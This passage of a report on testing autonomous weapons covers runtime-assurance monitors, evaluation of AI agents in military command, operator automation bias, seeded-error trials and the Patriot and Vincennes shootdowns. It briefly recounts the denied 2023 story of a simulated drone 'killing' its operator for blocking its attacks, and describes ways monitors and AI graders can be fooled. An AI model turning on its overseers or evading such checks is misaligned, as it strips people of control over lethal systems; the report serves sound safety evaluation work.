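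The detector flags unusual pictures, but the classifier can be right about an unusual picture and wrong about a familiar one. If the base starts flying the same model of drone as the enemy, pictures of friendly drones will look familiar, so the detector won't flag them.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance places a simple, thoroughly checked monitor between the weapon's complex software and its controls. The monitor compares each action the software proposes with a fixed limit and lets it through if it is within that limit. Otherwise, a switch hands control to a simple backup that does something safe, such as turning the weapon around or holding fire.

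The hunting munition must stay inside a square ten kilometres on each side. Suppose it flies at 40 metres a second and needs 200 metres to turn away from the edge. Its position estimate may be wrong by 50 metres, and it flies another 40 metres between the monitor's once-a-second checks. The monitor therefore has to switch at least 290 metres before the edge.

Engineers can test this rule thoroughly, and perhaps prove it correct, because it depends on a few measurable quantities. It works equally well whether the munition is chasing a missile launcher or a tractor. But it requires an accurate reading of the munition's position. If an enemy sends false satellite-navigation signals, the munition could cross the boundary while the monitor still registers it as inside.

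A rule such as "attack only missile launchers" is much harder to enforce. The monitor would need its own classifier to recognise a launcher, and that classifier would be about as hard to test as the original. Both classifiers would probably also use the same picture, so they might well make the same mistake.

Engineers can sometimes substitute something easier to measure. If the enemy's attack drones are all less than three metres long, the airbase gun's monitor could block fire at anything that appears longer than four metres. This would protect most helicopters even when the classifier misclassifies them. But a helicopter flying straight at the gun may appear less than three metres wide, so the monitor would not protect it. A ban on firing into the landing corridor would help if pilots stay in it.

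The Department of Defense advises that a weapon with a validated runtime monitor needs less evidence for certification. That is reasonable for harms the monitor can prevent. But a monitor that keeps a gun within its sector doesn't reduce the evidence needed to show that the gun can distinguish helicopters from drones inside that sector.

Switching control can also be dangerous. The department's guidebook describes a 2023 case study of an uncrewed aircraft that a neural network would fly. After the required airworthiness and safety reviews, a team studied how the human and automatic controllers might give unsafe commands. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. The protection meant to keep the aircraft within its limits was inadequate, and the manoeuvre meant to return control safely to a person "may not be so safe".

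### When the system is an AI agent

These methods are easier to apply if the software works the same way every time. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions and sources of information. In June 2026 the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing" when it launched Agent Network, which is meant to use such agents in battle management and targeting.

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing methods can support promises like this. They collected 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions that the practices make about the system under test, and argue that AI agents weaken all of them.

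| What testers usually assume | How an AI agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can divide the possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | The agent can invent new sequences of actions |
| They know what inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses which sensors and databases to consult |
| The system's connections to other systems are fixed | The agent may gain new tools or helper agents after testing |
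| Repeated trials measure the same stable process | Each step affects the next, so small differences can grow |
| Evidence stays valid until someone changes the system | The agent's memory can change its behaviour without a software update |
| The objective stays the same | The agent may change its priorities as the situation develops |
| Tests of the parts help predict the whole | Agents may exchange free text, which others can interpret in unexpected ways |
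| An operator can supervise the system | The operator may have too little time or understanding to intervene |

The airbase gun has fixed software and no long-term memory, so most of these assumptions still hold for it. But suppose the base buys an AI agent that assigns targets to five guns and keeps notes from one watch to the next. After a week of false alarms, the agent records that slow objects from the north are usually birds. It may now react more slowly to a real drone from the north, although nobody has changed the software and every test certificate still appears valid.

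Testing only a sample of each class of behaviour can miss dangerous cases. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that recommends where to send military units. It might recommend moving a maintenance unit between support areas, or moving the unit that is screening the main force, an hour before that force goes into action. A tester might put both in the class "reassign a unit" and try only one, although the second could leave the main force exposed.

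Testing each part separately can be equally misleading. In an experiment cited in the paper, an attacker who combined two AI models got unsafe output 43% of the time, though each model had complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment did not involve a military system, but it shows why testers need to attack the whole system.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods cannot support a broad claim such as "the system is safe". They set out ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support as the methods mature. For the agent that controls the five guns, testers might try to show that:

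- it works acceptably in a particular role, such as assigning guns at this base when there are no more than 20 tracks
- they can recognise an unsafe sequence of steps even if the final assignment looks right
- a separate program checks every order to fire against fixed rules before it takes effect
- its results stay within a stated range when they repeat the same raid with the same starting memory

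The check on orders to fire is essentially runtime assurance, with the same strengths and weaknesses. Checking the steps is harder because mistakes can be subtle. An official told Breaking Defense (2025) that AI planning tools in one American experiment made errors such as failing to account for the right kind of sensor for the weather. Testers can use another AI model to grade the steps, but the grader needs testing too. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised graders' false-positive rates by up to 90%.

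Most of the remaining claims are about tracing changes in behaviour, correcting the agent's memory and finding faults that appear only when several agents work together. The paper lists an operator's ability to supervise the agent as an assumption but doesn't assess it.

The paper is better evidence of gaps in published test methods than of how often agents fail in military use. It infers the eight weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, without testing any military system. It also notes that classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems, and that many of the proposed remedies are untested in military command.

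### Whether bounded claims are enough

A bounded claim covers a weapon's behaviour only in a stated role and set of conditions. Some people think such a claim can be enough to justify fielding a weapon, provided officials understand what it leaves out.

Wood argues that developers should expect failures, fix those they can and then decide whether they can reduce the remaining risks to an acceptable level. In 2023, news outlets reported that a simulated American drone had "killed" its operator for blocking its attacks. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and the colonel who told the story said it was a thought experiment. Wood thinks that even if the simulation had happened, it would have shown testing working as intended. He worries that if every failure leads to calls to cancel a weapon, developers will hide their failures. He also points out that armed forces have used autonomous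 weapons for decades.

ARI replies, in effect, that those decades are a poor guide to weapons that use machine learning. Older systems such as Patriot and Aegis follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace the causes of their failures. A learned classifier can fail without warning outside its training conditions, and an enemy will try to create such conditions. ARI therefore wants a person to be able to recognise and interrupt such failures. Some manufacturers seem to share this caution. Air Force Times reports that every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it always leaves the final strike decision to an operator.

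Soldiers may also choose to use a weapon outside the conditions specified for it. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. When crews needed to hit moving vehicles, they worked out techniques for doing so with the same bomb. Improvising like this with an autonomous weapon could make much of the test evidence irrelevant.

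ARI is right that a written limit does little unless something enforces it, but some limits can be enforced. The airbase gun stays in one place, a monitor can keep its fire within the sector, and testers can record what flies past the base for months before anyone connects the trigger. Bounded claims about its behavior could be enough to justify fielding it if the approving official accepts the remaining risk from unfamiliar drones and aircraft.

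The case for the hunting munition is much weaker. It would search 100 square kilometres that its developers may never have photographed, while the enemy hides real launchers and builds fake ones. A monitor could keep it inside that area, but its classifier would still determine whether it attacks a launcher or a lorry. An official who wanted to approve it should first ask for test results from places the developers did not use for training.

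## Testing whether operators catch errors and take back control

The airbase gun will sometimes classify a helicopter as a hostile drone. The operator then has about 20 seconds to notice the error and veto the attack. Testers can find out how often operators succeed only if they test the operators as thoroughly as the gun.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that automation leaves the operator to check that the machine is working correctly and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it isn't. The airbase operator spends hours watching a gun that rarely makes a mistake, and has only a few seconds to do better than the gun when it makes one.

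### How supervising dulls awareness

The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in people who supervise a task instead of doing it. In the best-known experiment, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people an expert system that automated a navigation task, then made the system fail. People who had lost track of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure, and how much awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive thinking. But they measured how people resumed a task after a breakdown, which is easier to notice than a single error, such as a mislabeled helicopter.

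In a later experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people did a simulated control task during which the automation failed several times. They performed best in normal conditions when the computer carried out their decisions, but with this arrangement they recovered less well when the computer failed.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis. They ranked the versions of each system from least to most automated and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. More automation was associated with better performance while the machine worked (0.51) and worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34, from nine experiments). Awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29), although results varied between experiments.

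The losses were much larger when the machine went from analysing information to selecting an action. For that change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but that figure seems to come from only two experiments. The airbase gun goes well beyond analysing information, since it fires unless someone stops it.

These correlations show the direction of an effect but not its size, so nobody can convert them into the share of errors an operator would miss. Most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the meta-analysis, doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. Lorenz and colleagues found the opposite effect in one case. When their automation failed, people took longer to identify the fault with medium automation than with high automation, apparently because high automation left them free to investigate.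 An evaluator can conclude that the problem is real, but has to measure its size on the weapon in question.

### How often people accept a wrong answer

The newest military evidence comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026). They gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wing and tail shapes. In most rounds, after answering, the cadets saw advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

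Kahn and Horowitz ran the same experiment in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. For a fair comparison with the cadets, the new study used only the 702 who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for these civilians.

Those percentages also count the rounds in which the AI was right. To judge a weapon, an evaluator needs the rate for only the rounds in which the AI was wrong. A regression in the paper estimates this rate at about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the civilians.

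Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI made the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The regression adjusts for practice scores, though probably not perfectly.

Real operators would probably do worse than the cadets' 8%. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short for the cadets to get bored, and every round included a prompt to reconsider. It measured errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice. It could not measure errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning, such as when an operator lets the gun fire at a helicopter.

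The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably overstates their distrust, because the number of rounds suggests that it includes people whose first answer already agreed with the AI.

Two other results bear on how to prepare operators. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), even though its advice was no more accurate. Telling operators that a gun has been certified in testing could likewise make them less likely to question it. Among the 9,000 adults, people who knew a little about AI were more prone to over-rely on it than those who knew a lot, similar to the curve psychologists have found for beginners' overconfidence.

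Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. Their participants played the operator of an armed drone. They briefly saw a series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire. After each choice, a robot agreed or disagreed at random, yet participants reversed most of the decisions it disputed, and their accuracy fell substantially. They could not look at the marked pictures again, so they had only a vague memory to weigh against the robot's confident advice. The airbase operator can check the camera picture, but in fog that picture may be little more reliable than a vague memory.

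The two experiments found very different rates, so neither can be used as an estimate for the airbase. They show how much the rate depends on whether people can check the machine's answer themselves.

### The joint risk

A wrongful engagement requires both a mistake by the gun and a miss by the operator:

**Risk of a wrongful engagement = P(gun is wrong) × P(operator misses it, given that the gun is wrong)**

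If the gun makes one mistake in 100 flights and the operator catches 90% of mistakes, the risk of an uncaught mistake is one in 1,000 flights. If the gun's mistakes are mostly hard cases and the operator catches only half of them, the risk is one in 200.

The words "given that the gun is wrong" are easy to lose when testers average over different conditions. Suppose 5% of flights take place in fog, and the gun and the operator both do worse there:

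| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Flights, out of 100,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Gun's error rate | 0.1% | 4% |
| Mistakes by the gun | 95 | 200 |
| Share the operator misses | 10% | 50% |
| Wrongful engagements | 9.5 | 100 |

The total is about 110 wrongful engagements per 100,000 flights, or one in roughly 900. If the testers reported only averages, they would say that the gun is wrong on 0.295% of flights and that the operator's miss rate, averaged over all flights, is 12%. Multiplying the two gives about 35 wrongful engagements per 100,000 flights, less than a third of the true figure. At 20 flights a day, the base would expect to shoot at a helicopter about every 141 days, when the real interval is about 46 days.

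In statistical terms, the multiplication leaves out the covariance, which measures how far two things rise and fall together:

**True risk = average gun error rate × average operator miss rate + covariance of the two**

The covariance is zero only if the operator does equally well on flights that are easy for the gun and flights that are hard for it. In this example, the covariance accounts for about two thirds of the risk. The operator would catch 88% of the gun's mistakes if they were spread evenly over all flights, but catches only 63% of its actual mistakes.

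### Why the two failures tend to coincide

The most obvious reason is that the gun and the operator look through the same camera, so fog affects both.

Hard cases also leave the operator less time. If fog delays the classification from 2,500 metres to 2,000, the operator has ten seconds instead of 20, which is too short for a veto that takes about 17. In a busy raid, the tracking software is more likely to swap two labels, and the operator has the least time to check them.

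The gun's output can itself cause the operator's mistake. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), people put in less effort when an AI gave a confident prediction. Overall, though, they gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. Fact-checking is very different from air defence, but an operator could make both mistakes, wrongly rejecting the gun's output on some tracks and barely looking at others.

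An enemy can also try to fool the software and the operator at the same time, for example by flying a drone along a helicopter's usual route or fitting it with lights like a helicopter's.

People tend to check a reliable machine less. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving the gun can therefore increase safety less than expected. If engineers cut the gun's error rate tenfold, from one in 100 to one in 1,000, but the operator's catch rate falls from 90% to 50%, the risk of an error that the operator misses only halves, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000.

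Operators are most useful against errors that a person can easily see. For example, a classifier that relies on the background might call a helicopter a drone, even in bright sunshine, because the helicopter is flying over unfamiliar ground. Almost anyone watching the camera feed would see the mistake. Testers can find out how many of the gun's errors are of this kind only by showing the errors to operators.

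### Designing the test

The Pentagon's operational test office has recognised for some years that it has to test people and machines together. Zacharias (2021), then the office's chief scientist, recommended in *Human-Autonomy Teaming* that the human and the system be tested as a single system, and emphasised training the two together beforehand. For weapons with a person on the loop, the Department of Defense advises testers to assess both how well the system detects anomalies and alerts people, and how well people respond. It also warns that questionnaires about what users thought of the system are not enough. But its guidebook doesn't specify how many errors to test or how to create them, and Richard and colleagues found that published test practices largely assume that the operator can supervise.

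Testers have to plant errors deliberately, which engineers call seeding, because the more accurate the gun is, the fewer chances they get to see whether its operator catches a mistake. If the gun misclassifies one helicopter in 100, they would need about 8,000 flights to see 80 mistakes, and if it misclassifies one in 10,000, they would need about 800,000.

The errors that testers plant should be ones the gun has actually made. Testers can collect them from the component tests, the simulations and the months when the gun monitored passing aircraft with its trigger disconnected. If they take a clear picture of a helicopter and change its label to "hostile drone", they will measure how well operators spot a mistake that the gun would rarely make.

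The operators in the trial should be ordinary trained crews from the units that will use the gun, not the manufacturer's staff or volunteers who like new equipment. They should work in the real shelter and at its usual screen, and their pictures and commands should cross the real radio link with its usual delay. The gun's trigger stays disconnected, but nothing on the screen should reveal this. The crews have to know that a trial will take place at some point that month, but they shouldn't know during which watch or what will go wrong.

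A four-hour watch might start at one in the morning and pass for two or three hours with nothing on the screen but birds and scheduled flights. The testers could then introduce one of these situations:

| Situation | Correct response |
|---|---|
| The gun confidently labels a helicopter as hostile and gives no prompt | Veto that attack |
| The gun asks whether a drone is a bird | Approve the attack |
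| Three objects turn red at once, and one is a helicopter | Veto one attack and allow two |
| The video freezes as a friendly aircraft enters the sector | Stop firing until the picture returns |
| The radio link drops and comes back during a raid | Check the tracks before letting the gun resume |
| A real attack arrives and the gun handles it correctly | Leave the gun alone |

The last row matters because operators who expect only errors will start vetoing everything.

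Testers should also vary the kind of error as much as they vary the operator's workload. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had drivers in a simulator take over from the automation when they met a pedestrian or a crashed car. Every driver faced both hazards under three conditions: with no other task, while holding a conversation, and while doing a memory task. The type of hazard affected the takeovers more than the distractions did, and pedestrians produced longer and more variable manoeuvres. A test that used only one kind of gun error could therefore give a misleading result, however tired or busy the testers made the operators.

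Simultaneous alarms are worth testing separately, since a single operator can handle only one of the gun's prompts in the 30-second window. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites some evidence from ships, a controlled study in which operators did worse supervising three vessels than one, and in which having 20 seconds to respond instead of 60 made a material difference.

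Testers also need to know who is in control at every moment. In the Department of Defense's case study of an uncrewed aircraft, the safety team found that the procedures for transferring control between the person and the software were sometimes ambiguous. At the airbase, the operator might take over the turret and then let go of the controls, expecting the gun to resume automatic fire when it needs a command first. The logs should show whether the operator and the software ever both had control, or neither did, and a short interview after the watch can establish who the operator thought was in control.

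### What to measure

Reaction time alone is a poor measure, because an operator can respond quickly but take the wrong action. For each seeded error, testers should record whether the operator caught it in time, how long the whole intervention took and whether the action was correct. They should also count needless overrides, meaning vetoes of attacks that should have gone ahead.

Suppose testers seed 80 errors. The operators notice 68 of them and respond to 61 before the gun would have fired. In five of those 61 cases, they shut down the gun in the middle of a raid when they should only have stopped it from firing at one aircraft. They therefore handle 56 of the 80 errors correctly, or 70%. Counting all 68 errors they noticed would give 85%.

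Testers have to report needless overrides alongside the catch rate, because an operator can catch more errors by vetoing more attacks of every kind. Suppose that in a year the gun begins ten attacks on friendly aircraft and 200 on hostile drones. A nervous operator vetoes nine of the ten wrong attacks, but also 60 of the 200 right ones. A calmer operator vetoes seven of the ten and only four of the 200. The nervous operator saves two more aircraft but lets 56 more drones through. Which is better depends on what the drones carry and who is in the aircraft, and the approving official should make that choice openly before the test.

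Testers may also want to know why an operator missed an error. They can stop a simulation without warning, blank the screen and ask the operator what was on it, what it meant and what was about to happen. These questions cover perception, comprehension and projection, the three parts of situation awareness that the Department of Defense recommends measuring. If the operator saw the track but believed it was a drone, a louder alarm probably won't help. But the questions prompt operators to pay attention, so testers should ask them in separate sessions and leave those sessions out of the catch rate.

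Even a careful trial cannot reproduce the fear of a real attack. The Department of Defense notes that its methods rely on people responding fairly predictably, which they may not do under stress.

### How many errors to seed

Testers can work out the number of errors from the precision they want. If the true catch rate is *p*, the usual 95% margin of error after *n* independent trials is:

**Margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)**

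For a catch rate of 70% and a margin of ten percentage points, the number of seeded errors needed, *n*, is 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.1², or about 81. A test of that size would show that the catch rate is probably between 60% and 80%. If the gun is wrong on one flight in 100, the joint risk is between two and four wrongful engagements per 1,000 flights, and a cautious official would use the higher figure.

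Halving the margin to five points would take about 320 errors. Splitting the original 80 errors evenly between clear weather and fog would widen the margin for each condition. If operators catch half of the errors in fog, 40 foggy trials give a margin of about 15 points. Testers should therefore run most of their trials in the conditions where the gun makes most of its mistakes.

The formula also assumes that each trial is independent, but one sharp-eyed operator may catch nearly everything and a colleague very little. If each operator faces *m* errors, the 80 trials are worth only:

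**Effective number of trials = 80 ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)**

Here ρ measures how similar one operator's results are to each other, from zero (no more similar than results from different operators) to one (identical). With eight operators, ten errors each and a ρ of 0.1, the 80 trials provide as much information as about 42 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 10 percentage points to 14. Using 16 operators and about 150 errors in total would bring it back to 10. A manufacturer that tests only three operators learns little about how others would perform, even if it seeds hundreds of errors.

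The hardest problem is that seeding errors changes how operators behave. In service, a gun that misclassifies one flight in 100 would make a mistake about every five days, or once in 30 four-hour watches. Testers who seed an error every ten minutes could collect 80 in just over 13 hours of watches, but after the first hour they would be measuring an alert operator who knows that the gun is unreliable and is looking for the next error.

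One error per watch is much better, and 80 watches take 320 hours, which is feasible if the programme makes it a priority. But that is still 30 times the error rate in service, and testing at the service rate would take 2,400 watches. If a gun misclassifies one flight in 10,000, an operator might never see a mistake in an entire posting, and no affordable test could reproduce that.

Testers can at least measure how much the frequency of seeded errors affects the catch rate. They could give some crews an error every 20 minutes and others one error per watch. If the first group catches 90% and the second 70%, the catch rate in service is probably below 70%. Testers could also report separately how each operator did on the first error, before anyone had reason to expect a second. With 20 operators, the catch rate on first errors would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, but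 it might still be the most realistic figure in the report.

### Whether training helps

The West Point results are encouraging about training, but they come from cadets on a multi-year course that covers AI throughout. A two-day course for gun crews might not have the same effect. If people who know a little about AI over-rely on it most, a short, enthusiastic introduction could even increase over-reliance.

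Training with deliberately staged machine failures seems more promising. Earlier research has found that experiencing such failures affects how people use automation, but none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included this training, so their results can't show whether it would reduce the losses the meta-analysis found. The airbase could show crews the gun's actual mistakes, including those made in fog, and let them practise the veto. This would also teach them where the gun is weak, which is more useful than telling them to stay vigilant.

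An official should ask for evidence that the training worked, but small improvements are hard to prove. Testers would need about 290 seeded errors with trained crews and another 290 with untrained crews to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 70% to 80%. For a rise from 70% to 90%, they would need only about 60 per group. A ten-point improvement that a supplier reports from a trial with 40 errors could easily be due to chance.

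### Changing what the operator sees

Interface changes do the most good when they help operators with the cases that the gun gets wrong. In the fog example, if better training raised the operator's catch rate in clear weather from 90% to 99%, wrongful engagements would fall only from about 110 to 101 per 100,000 flights. If a new display instead raised the catch rate in fog from 50% to 80%, they would fall to about 50.

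A sharper screen won't achieve that if the camera can't see through the fog. The operator needs information that doesn't come from the camera, such as the helicopter's transponder signal, the day's flight schedule or a radio link to the pilot. These sources can fail too, since a transponder may be off or a schedule out of date, but they are unlikely to fail because of fog. The operator is therefore less likely to be wrong at the same time as the gun.

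Explaining the gun's outputs to the operator is a weaker remedy. According to a review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs get people to engage critically and check the answer independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. An operator who would otherwise have looked at the picture might instead accept "Hostile drone, 97%, matches wing shape." Lorenz and colleagues likewise said that their favourable result for high automation depended on an interface that let people find and sample the relevant information efficiently.

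### Keeping the operator involved

Another approach is to make the operator do part of the identification. The software could hide its label for each object until the operator has identified it, so that a disagreement between them becomes a warning. This keeps the operator thinking actively, which the participants in Endsley and Kiris's experiment had apparently stopped doing.

Following this rule takes time, however. If the operator needs 11 seconds to understand and decide about each track, ten tracks take 110 seconds, but an attacking drone reaches the base 80 seconds after detection. The rule would therefore fail in a raid, even if it worked on a quiet night. A simpler requirement, such as pressing a button every few minutes, shows only that the operator is awake. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns that automation can harm overall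 performance if it only turns the operator's work into other, more diffuse forms, and frequent confirmations could easily do that.

The gun could also request approval only when its confidence is low. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. That would give the airbase operator fewer and more interesting decisions. But a mistaken fact-check does far less harm than a missile or a burst of gunfire, and the policy would not catch confident mistakes. The Air Force's experimental target-recognition program was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence, so under this policy it would have referred very few decisions to its operators.

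Basing the rule on something outside the classifier would be safer. The gun could require approval whenever a separate sensor measures visibility below two kilometres or a friendly aircraft is due in the sector. It would then not fire at the helicopter if the operator did not respond. However, a real drone might get through in fog while the operator hesitates, and an enemy who learns the rule will attack in bad weather.

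The base could also consider seeding errors in service, because the extra alertness that distorts a test is useful on duty. The software could occasionally show a false label on a friendly aircraft and tell the operator afterwards whether they had caught it. Engineers would have to make certain that the gun could never fire at an aircraft the software had deliberately mislabelled, and operators might start to dismiss real errors as drills. If the crews passed their original test with frequent seeding, the base has a strong reason to continue it, since they may catch fewer errors once the drills stop.

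## Reading past accidents for signs of handover failure

Accidents show how crews behaved when lives were at stake and they weren't expecting an error, as operators in a trial with seeded errors probably are. Inquiry reports often contain enough detail to reconstruct what the machine displayed, what the operator could still have done and how long they had to do it. An evaluator can then work out which test would have revealed the weakness.

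The best-documented cases involve the Patriot air defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

### The Tornado

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado began descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, the crew's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence,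 as their rules allowed. The missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight profile and its lack of response to identification signals. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

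Two kinds of IFF, one encrypted and one unencrypted, might have prevented the attack. The battery's encrypted IFF was working, but the Tornado's had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked it before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any queries during the flight. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted IFF, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

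The crew had little chance of learning the truth from anyone else. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, using the word to mean that the battery was working alone, not that the machine was working without its crew.

The Patriot crew had a minute, much longer than the 17 seconds the airbase operator needs for a veto, but they had almost no information that gave them a reason to hold fire. The board found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the object had been a missile, waiting could have killed them, and the Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training covered generic threats and included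 little on recognising false alarms.

Testers could have found the classification problem by flying friendly aircraft down their normal landing routes with IFF switched off. A second trial, without the battery's communications equipment, would have shown how little the crew could find out in a minute. Each fault was fairly ordinary by itself, but the board listed eight contributory factors, and a test plan that tried them one or two at a time could easily have missed their combined effect.

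### The order that fired a missile

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired again. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could choose a target but not fire at it. This account comes from *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

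On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare for a possible attack. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to search for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

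This is an almost pure example of a handover failure. With the launchers on standby, the batteries could not fire until a person acted, so they worked much like semi-autonomous weapons. One order turned them back into operator-supervised weapons. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight. He doubted that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged the F/A-18, since they were shooting at what the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

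A single simulator exercise could have exposed the problem. Testers could have put the batteries in automatic mode with the launchers on standby, inserted a false track, and asked the director to get ready without firing. If the simulated launcher had fired, they would have known that the order to prepare was also an order to shoot. Finding a fault like this doesn't require a large sample, but it does require testing the safeguard as well as the weapon, and commanders had introduced this safeguard in the middle of a war.

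The airbase gun could have the same fault. Suppose the operator stops all firing while the gun has a helicopter selected, checks the screen, and then lifts the stop to deal with a drone. If the helicopter is still at the top of the firing order, the gun will shoot at it immediately. Evaluators should therefore test every control that removes a block on firing, with a wrong target already selected.

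### Why the crews trusted Patriot

Patriot defended well against ballistic missiles in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the defence secretary, found that batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of these engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did too. But over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The board concluded that a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust its software, suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for skies with few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

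Some invented figures show why the mix matters. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly sortie in 5,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 sorties, that produces about eight false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so nearly half of all alarms are false. If the enemy had fired 500 missiles, fewer than 2% of the alarms would have been false. Although the software is equally accurate in both wars, trusting every alarm would be sensible only in the second.

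Patriot's actual error rate also depends heavily on what one counts. It shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but by Hawley's count, two of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, which is 18%. Testers would have needed about 61,500 flights without a mistake to show beforehand that the error rate per sortie was no higher than it turned out to be. They could have found this weakness only by deliberately creating the conditions in which the system would fail, not by counting ordinary flights.

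The Defense Science Board wrote that the encrypted IFF "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and that the Board remained puzzled why nobody had mustered the support for a robust fix. More testing would not have helped much, because the weakness was already known. An approving official should ask which known faults have not been fixed, as well as which tests the weapon has passed.

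The board wanted new software, displays and training to give operators more control over a Patriot battery. Hawley agrees that the crews trusted the machine too much, but is more doubtful that supervision can be made reliable. He describes the automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement. Its logic came from Safeguard, which was designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was much less to confuse it. In his view, people are very poor at watching such a system and stepping in at the right moment, and with a badly trained crew it is fully automatic in practice.

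Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he had a reason to see the accidents as confirmation. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also identified training crews to trust the system as a problem. Later events also support him. The Army began to teach crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar errors still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not go as planned. He blamed short training, "rote drills" and personnel practices that reassign people before they become proficient.

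Commanders can also overcorrect. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask for permission. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction would have done.

### USS Vincennes and the data nobody read correctly

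On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack them. But the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked it climbing, according to recordings studied in Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation. The captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

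The Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification, but the Vincennes crew had correct data showing the aircraft climbing and reported that it was descending, so too much trust in the machine does not explain that mistake. The Vincennes crew was already in a battle and expected an attack, which probably influenced how they read an ambiguous contact.

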